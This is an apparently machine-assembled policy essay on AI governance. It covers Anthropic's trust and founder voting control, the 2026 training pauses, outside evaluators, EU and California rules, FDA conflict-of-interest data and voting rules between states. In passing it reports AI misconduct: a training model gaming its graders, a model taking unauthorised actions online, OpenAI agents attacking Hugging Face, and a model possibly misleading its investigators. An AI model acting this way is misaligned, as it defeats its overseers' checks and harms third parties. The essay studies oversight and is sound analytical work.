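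Even with every seat filled, the trust's majority may be less secure than it looks. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of a CTV News story, the trust elects only three directors freely. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee has to consent, and Head Topics expects the founders to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. If this account is right, and the trust's three directors and the other three each vote as a bloc, neither bloc has a majority without the seventh director, the one who needs the committee's consent. The two blocs and that director then each have a third of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, while a trust with four reliable directors would have all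 of it. If the committee withheld its consent and the old tie-break still applied, the board would again be split three to three, with the chief executive deciding.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, the company asked its shareholders to give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

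The seven founders now jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders decides how those votes are cast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four founders who agree can therefore decide any general shareholder vote, and public shareholders, who have up to 49.9% of the votes, can't outvote them.

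If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split the same way as the public's, as Lichtenberg explains, so the public decides. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to The Standard, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust. Anthropic's original design let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing let nobody convert the trust's share without its agreement, so any way around the trustees must have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. In the new structure, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees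 have their own class of shares, Class E, which votes only on certain protected matters.

At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and staff defeated a board that had no financial stake in the company, with the help of a threat to leave. At Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, the same coalition could win a vote instead. Anthropic's arrangement protects the trust from outside investors, who might want faster releases, but much less from insiders. Insiders may care more about safety than the average investor does, but the trust is also supposed to check their decisions.

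### Who decided the pauses of 2026

The table reconstructs the main decisions in 2026 to hold back models or training, or to resume. It draws mainly on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September row comes from reports by the Press Trust of India and by Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

| When | Decision | Who decided | Known role of outsiders |
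|---|---|---|---|
| April | Freeze changes to training environments for about a month | Anthropic | None |
| Summer | Pause some frontier training for two weeks | OpenAI | None |
| Summer | Pause cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Anthropic | The evaluator METR was to review the incidents afterwards |
| 7 August | Slow the development of the model Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI told the White House |
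| 28 August and 1 September | Restart a large training run, then clear Astra for release | OpenAI | Outside testers looked for weaknesses |
| September | Pause other work on the most capable models, then shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None |

Neither company mentions a vote by any outside stakeholder. OpenAI writes "we" throughout its account and doesn't refer to its board, its foundation or the safety committee. Anthropic doesn't mention its board or its trust. These bodies may have met in private, and directors often influence executives without a formal vote. But if the safety committee reviewed Astra's release, the public can't tell what it asked or whether anyone disagreed.

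The White House had no vote on OpenAI's decision to delay Astra either. OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI followed a rule it had set in advance when it paused training. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The commitment mattered because pausing was costly when both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to sell shares to the public.

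OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It announced this on 1 September, in the same document in which it reported that Astra had reached the Critical level. The evidence included its own tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests from people using known tricks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards, such as automatic monitors, are meant to catch what the model doesn't refuse. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the public is a value judgement, and only OpenAI is on record as having made it.

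Anthropic reached a different conclusion after similar incidents. In August it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that it had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could repeal the rule because it had written it, and none of the groups that the promise protected had a vote on the change.

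Anthropic has provided the most detailed record of how such decisions go wrong. Its automated monitors flag flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, because a model that can cheat on them may learn to cheat elsewhere. A person then decides whether each flag is right. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. But Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes kept flawed environments in use by dismissing correct flags as false alarms, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

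By contrast, OpenAI's default for its most serious alerts is to pause rather than keep training, though its own employees still make the decision. Its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### Evaluators inside the companies

According to Landemore and Tang, the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would have ongoing access much like an employee's. They could report on a company's pace but not change it.

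Reports can matter even if they don't bind anyone. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic discussed that case alongside three of its own and changed its rules for outside testers. However, the institute doesn't depend on Anthropic for its budget, so its candour is only weak evidence that an evaluator that did would be as candid.

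So far there is more evidence of commitment than of results. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still intended in late October to have the evaluators, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. If the evaluators found that Anthropic was moving too fast, the company could therefore reply that it was waiting for its rivals to agree to slow down too.

The pledges would have more force if an evaluator's published report were a condition of release. At present, a developer can release a model even if the evaluator resigns, runs out of time or can't get a document. The condition would give the developer a reason to hand over documents quickly. It would also give the developer more reason to choose a friendly evaluator, so someone else would need to appoint the evaluator.

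Outside access would also address another complaint. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that when Anthropic withholds a model as too dangerous, it improves its image while making it harder for independent experts to check its claims. She notes that the company hadn't compared the model with existing security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. Evaluators could supply those figures without a public release, but only if the company let them publish their findings.

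### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so only a company's own promise commits it to having an auditor, unlike where state law requires one.

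Board committees add little to oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-known arrangements. OpenAI has had one since 2024. Anthropic's October filing described a safety and risk committee with two members, the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard. The trust appears to have elected both as directors, which gives them some distance from management. But if the committee decides by majority, either member can block any action by voting no, and management then proceeds as planned.

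An external auditor could add more by checking whether a company followed its own procedures, for example whether staff paused a run 30 minutes after an unresolved alert. Auditors would be less useful for judging whether the procedures are strict enough, unless someone other than the company sets the standard. A developer that chooses its auditor can also replace one it finds too thorough.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and in October he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. An overseer can embarrass a company that breaks its commitments but cannot penalize it, because the accord is voluntary. The only parties to the accord were the six signatories and the president, which left out workers, users and other governments.

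### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. It took its first cases in 2020. Meta put $130 million for the board, and another $150 million in 2022, into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. The board picks its cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. A panel of five drafts each decision, and a majority of the full board must approve it. Meta must then carry it out unless doing so would break the law.

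The board has had little trouble reaching decisions, and it has overturned Meta more often than it has upheld it. The board tends to pick doubtful cases, so these reversals don't mean that Meta is usually wrong. They do suggest that a company can fund an oversight board without controlling its votes, at least if the company provides the money in advance and can't dismiss the members.

The decisions of Meta's Oversight Board are binding only on individual posts. In 2023 the board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took the video down but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticize the company afterwards for acting hastily.

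Meta also tried to use the board to settle a decision it didn't want to make alone. In January 2021 it suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely and asked the board to rule on the suspension. The board upheld it but objected that Meta's rules included no indefinite penalty, and gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Meta chose a two-year suspension. A board with narrow powers can be right to send a question back, but doing so leaves the decision with the company.

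A frontier developer could copy the narrow remit of Meta's Oversight Board by letting a council make a binding decision on a single question, such as whether the company has met its own published condition for restarting a paused training run. But the developer would have more to lose by obeying than Meta does. One post is worth almost nothing to Meta, yet in 2021 the board complained that the company hadn't been fully open about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. With a release worth billions, a developer would have far more reason to withhold evidence or rewrite the council's charter.

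### Speed, expertise and conflicts of interest

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that outsiders are slow and know less. A council can't meet within 30 minutes of an alert. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its graders instead of doing the task, and they rolled back three days of training. A council could not easily have noticed this. Later the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work without waiting for anyone's approval.

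Anthropic makes a similar case for its founders, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. If ordinary investors controlled the company, they might punish it for a costly pause. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves a small group to decide questions of safety and access for years.

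The need for speed justifies letting insiders stop a run, but not letting them restart it alone. OpenAI held back some of its larger runs for more than two weeks, and Anthropic kept some of its riskier environments closed for several weeks. A standing council with access to the evidence could have met in that time. It would have to keep details of security flaws secret, and each day of review would be expensive for the developer, but nobody would have to decide in 30 minutes.

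Expertise doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a short pause, but a long one would be much harder. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, which is also the kind of development people most want to slow down.

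The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but a founder with about 240 million shares would still keep almost $4 billion worth at the offer price of $83. The trustees have no such stake, which is the main reason to value the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Trustees who aren't specialists would depend on evidence from the company to judge its models.

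Nobody has yet seen how the trust will decide when safety is expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit, according to Head Topics. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the two, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that lost its records because of a runaway model couldn't sue under that law unless it owned that much stock.

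## How stakeholder seats and outside auditors work in AI regulation

Unlike a company's own trust or safety committee, a regulator can demand documents that a developer would rather keep private, fine the developer and order it to withdraw a model. The European Union and California have both passed laws that bring outsiders into this work. The EU gave governments, stakeholders and scientists seats on bodies that advise the European Commission, the EU's executive. California's legislators considered a commission with reserved seats but wrote rules for private auditors instead.

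### Who advises and who decides under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets up three advisory bodies around the Commission.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative of each of the 27 member states | National governments | Advise and publish opinions |
| Advisory Forum | Companies large and small, civil society, academics, and five permanent members from EU agencies and standards bodies | The Commission, except for the permanent members | Advise |
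| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | The Commission | Warn the Commission about a model and ask it to demand documents |
| Commission, through its AI Office | Officials | – | Demand documents, test models, require a restriction or recall, and fine |

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could go ahead with a decision about a particular model even if all 27 governments on the Board opposed it. In a separate committee, governments do have a binding vote on measures such as giving a code of practice legal force across the Union.

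Each state has one vote on the Board. The Act requires a two-thirds majority, or 18 of the 27 states, to adopt the Board's rules of procedure, and leaves other voting arrangements to those rules. A national representative chairs the meetings, but the Commission's AI Office prepares the agenda. The Board therefore depends on the institution it advises to put awkward subjects on its agenda. One advantage of a purely advisory body is that disagreement among its members can't stop the Commission from acting.

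The Act requires the Advisory Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large firms within the commercial group. This prevents companies from taking all the seats, although a large company can still send better-prepared people than a small charity can. The forum elects its own two co-chairs, which gives it some independence from the Commission. It must meet at least twice a year, but if it met only that often, it would miss most decisions about individual models.

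The Commission set up the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At least 80% of its members must come from the EU or closely associated European countries, and no country may have more than three. A third of the members, meaning 20 people from at least seven countries, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The low threshold suits requests for information, because a mistaken request does little damage and a reluctant majority can't block one.

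The panel can also issue a formal alert when a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't require it to. A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU, so the model stays on the market if none of these bodies acts. A developer can therefore avoid a restriction by persuading just one institution not to act.

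### Drafting the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in broad terms. For example, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly meaning large-scale dangers that come with advanced capabilities. A code of practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the law.

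Work on the code began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, which had first met in September 2024, judged the code adequate in August. The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel played no part because the Commission hadn't set them up yet.

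The participants commented in writing and at meetings, but they never voted on the text. The chairs decided what to change. This probably avoided deadlock, because a thousand people with opposed interests were unlikely to agree on a text if approval required a high threshold. It also made a participant's influence depend on access to the chairs.

The AI Office gave model providers more access by inviting them to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to all participants. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that the providers had used their position to weaken the code. They said other participants at the large online meetings could do little more than submit questions and vote on which ones the chairs should answer.

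The critics' best example was large-scale discrimination, which early drafts listed among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process, saying that industry had too much influence. The final code names four risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which restores part of what the third draft had removed.

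The Commission answered complaints about access by saying that it was the providers who would have to follow the code, and that all participants could read the minutes of the providers' separate workshops. The chairs presented the third draft as shorter and clearer, and said it took account of comments on the second. Companies know their own systems, so it is reasonable to ask them whether they can carry out a requirement. But the code also affects people who might suffer discrimination, and they had no separate workshops.

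The unequal access is well documented, but its effect on the text is harder to establish. Some chairs may have concluded on their own that discrimination depends more on how someone uses a model than on its capabilities. The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. The final code expects signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the signatory searches for evaluators and can't find any. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

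Meta's refusal doesn't show that the process was balanced, because a code can be too strict for Meta and still weaker than one written with equal access. The chairs could have made this easier to settle by publishing each significant change with the comments that prompted it.

### Registered auditors in California

California's rules matter outside the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, about the people who check these companies.

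AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell a "covered" audit, which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the main independence rules bar auditors from taking on a company in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity, assessing their own earlier work, or assigning someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

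The law is less strict about auditors who later go to work for a company they have audited. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after finishing the audit. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could apparently write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company the next day, and Karpf worries about capture by this route. The exemption for licensed accountants from some of the independence rules is easier to defend, because a state board already supervises them.

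SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it has the expertise to assess an AI model's risks, which is a harder task than checking whether a company followed its own procedures. The company being assessed may pay the organisation, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the organisation may still hope to be hired again.

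California's SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an auditor as a condition of developing or running an AI system, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the mistaken impression that companies must now undergo audits.

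Companies have one incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider the audit, though it doesn't settle the case. The incentive is weak for a developer whose audit might go badly, because the report could also help the plaintiff.

California has written detailed rules about who may audit but hasn't required any frontier developer to accept an audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes an Illinois bill that would make developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million undergo a yearly compliance audit. The Illinois legislature passed it in May with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. A draft federal law would require outside verification twice a year.

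### The commission that disappeared

The earliest text of SB 813 collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) concerned how long occupational therapists must keep client records. In 2025 legislators replaced that text with legal protection for AI developers, and they then changed who would be in charge twice before the bill became law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which a private body designated by the attorney general would certify models, and developers of certified models would be immune from civil claims for harm. A later version weakened the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

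The version of June 2026 instead created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. It would have had seven members:

- one from an AI business with more than 100 workers
- one from an AI business with fewer than 100 workers
- an academic with experience of AI safety research
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers
- the president of the state's accountancy board
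- the attorney general

The last two could have sent someone in their place. The commission would have written the standards that auditors apply, so it would have been a stakeholder council with a decision to make.

Industry would have held two of the commission's seven seats, too few for a majority. The governor would have appointed the first five members, enough to control the commission if they were loyal to him. Encode, an advocacy group, asked for shared appointments, and the bill's author agreed to give each house of the legislature one. If those came out of the governor's five, he would have chosen three of seven members, but if they were extra seats, he would still have chosen a majority, five of nine.

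Later drafts collected by CalMatters show that legislators cut the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. This removed the only guaranteed seats for workers and civil society. The agency must convene working groups, but the only members the law requires are AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults unions, consumer groups and other parties "as appropriate".

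When engineers from rival companies serve in the same working group, each can challenge a standard that would suit only the other's employer. This doesn't help when all the companies want the same thing, such as a cheaper test. The working groups only advise the agency, which makes the decisions, so their disagreements can't cause deadlock. But the advice may come mostly from people who build AI or study its dangers, and workers who fear losing their jobs to it aren't guaranteed a place in the groups.

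Business opposition may have contributed to the change. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people couldn't have enough expertise to oversee standards for fields as different as health care and transport. The Assembly committee took this point seriously and suggested either folding the commission further into a state agency or relying more on working groups. The final law does something close to both. The Chamber's objection could be both self-serving and correct, and the published versions of the bill don't show whether legislators acted on its merits or in response to business pressure.

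California legislators had also removed audit requirements from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and from a law on companion chatbots. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules for auditors rather than opposition to audits. Its evidence was a letter from business groups that had opposed AB 1405, so this explanation needs testing. If the committee was right, companies should put up less resistance to the next bill requiring audits, now that the rules exist.

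### What the September order produced

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an order that moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year. It also called for experts to suggest stronger laws within two months. Random Lengths News reports that the experts were to consider ideas such as placing verification organisations inside AI companies and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

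The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts: former White House digital chief Jason Goldman and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and be able to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training and release.

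Many of the recommendations would change parts of the decision rule that the September laws did not change. The table compares the recommendations with the laws, using details from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

| Question | Law at the time of the report | Recommendation |
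|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer accept outside checks? | No | Yes, throughout development |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer | The state should consider assigning one |
| What do regulators see? | No general right to an auditor's findings | Unredacted findings |
| How soon must developers report a critical incident? | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
| Can the state stop a dangerous model at once? | No | Yes, subject to review by a court |

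The proposal to assign evaluators addresses a problem that at least one evaluator has described from experience. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. His testimony doesn't show that anyone softened a report, but he has no obvious reason to invent the problem.

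Evaluators can also come to depend on a developer for money and tools. According to TNW, METR used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR read more than 70,000 messages using a model from the same family as the one under investigation, and it published its findings even though it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. Assigning evaluators wouldn't solve this problem unless someone also paid for computing power that the developer doesn't control. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and those agreements let OpenAI choose the evaluator.

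A shutdown order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, so the developer would have to persuade a judge to lift it. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. They would also have to use the mildest measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The emergency office would then investigate what had happened. Very few people could therefore make a fast decision, with a slower check by a court afterwards. Xiyue proposes a similar division of work, with a citizens' assembly in place of the court.

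None of the four panel members formally represented workers, users, another country or a frontier developer. The report covers only catastrophic risks and leaves out job losses, discrimination and harm to children, although it argues that qualified auditors could later test for other harms. A panel with a union member might have asked for a wider scope, but the order had already directed the experts towards catastrophic failures.

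The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue incident reporting and shutdown powers, and Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation. Developers will be able to lobby over each recommendation, as industry did after the French climate convention.

### What policy experts say about capture

The disputes in Brussels and Sacramento leave open how companies influence AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States who had seen this influence, and recorded which channels came up.

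| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The last concern fits the complaint about the European code, whose critics accepted its attention to weapons and cyberattacks but objected that it had dropped discrimination from the risks it covered. Most of the channels in the table operate before a council votes, so reserved seats do little about them unless the members can also add items to the agenda and get information from someone other than the developers.

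Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers, stricter disclosure and better access for civil society. These are sensible responses to what the experts described, but the interviews didn't test whether any of them works.

The study has other limits. Seventeen people can't represent everyone who works on AI policy, and the researchers recorded perceptions, not documented cases. A channel that 15 people mentioned may be easier to notice than one that seven mentioned. The study also doesn't show how often industry influence made a policy worse, because companies can also set agendas by pointing out real problems. It covers only one country, in a period before the incidents of 2026. It is best used as a list of places to look for industry influence.

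### Financial ties on drug committees

There is better data on how outside advice relates to decisions about medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, often asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The votes don't bind the agency. The committees usually include a consumer representative who can vote and an industry representative who can speak but can't vote. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that, for meetings from 2010 to 2021, the FDA approved 97% of drugs after a favourable vote and about a third after an unfavourable one.

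Many committee members have worked for drug companies. Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004 and found that at least one participant disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of them. Only about 1% of participants stepped aside because of a conflict. In meetings about particular products, excluding the votes of people with conflicts usually made the margin less favorable to the drug, but it never changed which side had the majority.

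Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used a larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. It compared the odds that members with different financial ties would vote for the company whose drug was under review.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, compared with a member who has none | Chance of a yes vote if an unconnected member's chance is 50% |
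|---|---|---|
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 times (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| Only to the company | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board of that company only | 4.97 times | 83% |

The last column shows her odds converted into percentages, for illustration. These percentages help explain why Lurie and colleagues found no reversed majorities. On a committee of nine whose members vote independently, replacing one unconnected member with someone from the 60% row raises the chance of a majority for the drug from 50% to 53%. Someone from the 83% row raises it to 59%. A few such members matter most when the others are evenly divided, which is also when an agency most needs advice.

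The figures don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may hire experts who already like its products and would have voted for the drug without being paid. This distinction matters less than it seems for the design of a council, because a company that can fill seats with its supporters gains an advantage whether or not its money influenced them.

### The order of voting

FDA committee members used to vote one after another, so each heard the earlier votes. Around 2007, the agency switched to simultaneous voting to stop members from following those who spoke first. Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to study the old system and found evidence that later voters had copied earlier ones.

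Suppose members vote in turn, and each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time but ignores it and copies the leading side once that side is ahead by two votes. The first few votes then decide the result, and the later members' evidence goes unused.

| Members | Majority is right when all vote at once | Majority is right when they vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 73% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 69% |

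In the model, a large committee that votes in turn wastes nearly all of the evidence its extra members bring. A chair who chooses who speaks first also gains influence over the result, and a developer would have an obvious reason to try to influence the first speaker. The loss of evidence should be smaller in real committees, because members discuss the evidence before they vote and those who agree with earlier speakers may have learned something from them. Still, simultaneous voting takes almost no extra effort, and members can explain their votes afterwards.

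### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

Pham-Kanter's finding about ties to several companies seems encouraging for judgments about individual AI developers, because the main evaluators work with more than one. An evaluator that depends equally on OpenAI and Anthropic has little reason to favour one over the other. But on a question that affects all developers alike, such as how strict a standard should be, those ties would all favour the same answer. The finding covers only votes on individual drugs, so it offers no reassurance about industry-wide rules.

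AI experts may also have more at stake. A doctor on an FDA committee might have received a consulting fee, while a former employee of a frontier developer might own shares worth millions. The drug figures can't be used to predict how such a person would vote, but they are a reason to ask for details of the tie, because a single label for all conflicts would have hidden the difference between a member at 54% and one at 83%.

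The largest difference is that a drug company must hand over trial results before the vote, because it can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. The agency's own staff check those results before the committee meets. Under the AI Act and California's September laws, a developer can release a model without approval. If a council asked for test results and the developer delayed, the members might have very little evidence to consider, even if they had no financial ties and all voted at the same moment.

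## How voting rules between states have worked

Governments have less power over each other than the FDA has over a drug company. If one country's developers endanger people elsewhere, other countries can usually restrain those developers only through a body that the first country agreed to join, under a voting rule it helped write.

### Voting rules in 266 organisations

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) recorded the original voting rule in the main body of each of 266 organisations that states founded between 1944 and 2005. About 44% gave each country one vote and decided by majority, 35% required unanimity, and 18% gave some members more votes than others. The founders of the remaining nine left the choice for later. Members may adjust the voting weights, but they seldom replace the rule.

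Requiring unanimity protects members but slows decisions. Majority voting is faster but deters states that expect to lose. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but gives weak ones few reasons to comply.

People who work in international organisations seem to think that consensus rules make these organisations less effective. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) used a survey to compare how well 49 organisations solved problems and how legitimate their decisions were. According to Forethought's informal overview, perceived problem-solving was lower under consensus rules, and higher in bodies with independent secretariats, regional membership or a habit of deliberation. These are opinions, and officials may blame the consensus rule for disagreements that would have arisen under any rule.

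Among 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011, those that moved from vetoes towards majority voting tended to make more decisions in the long run, though this result was unclear under some statistical methods. Admitting outside groups such as charities, companies and scientists was associated with more decisions where majority voting was common, and with fewer where every state kept a veto. Giving stakeholders seats may therefore achieve little in a body where any government can block their proposals. The decision counts give a landmark agreement the same weight as a routine statement, so they don't show that the extra decisions were good.

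Consensus usually means that nobody formally objects, so a government can let a proposal pass without supporting it. If a government does object, its influence depends on whether the members can vote instead. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), members rarely vote, but they know who would win, so a member without enough votes gains little by continuing to object. Payton calls this bargaining in "the shadow of the vote". Where the rules don't provide for a vote, consensus gives every member a veto. Gould (2016) finds that consensus has become more common, and suggests that democratic governments like it because it hides the bargains they make. In an AI council, that would make it harder for the public to find out who had weakened a restriction.

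### Four bodies and who can block them

All four bodies in this table let a minority stop what most members want, but they give that ability to different groups.

| Body | What an important decision needs | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | One permanent member |
| IMF, when it changes its articles or voting shares | 85% of the votes | The United States |
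| International Seabed Authority's council | Two thirds of those voting, with no chamber opposed | Three of its 36 members |
| Council of the EU | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population | Four states with more than 35% of the population |

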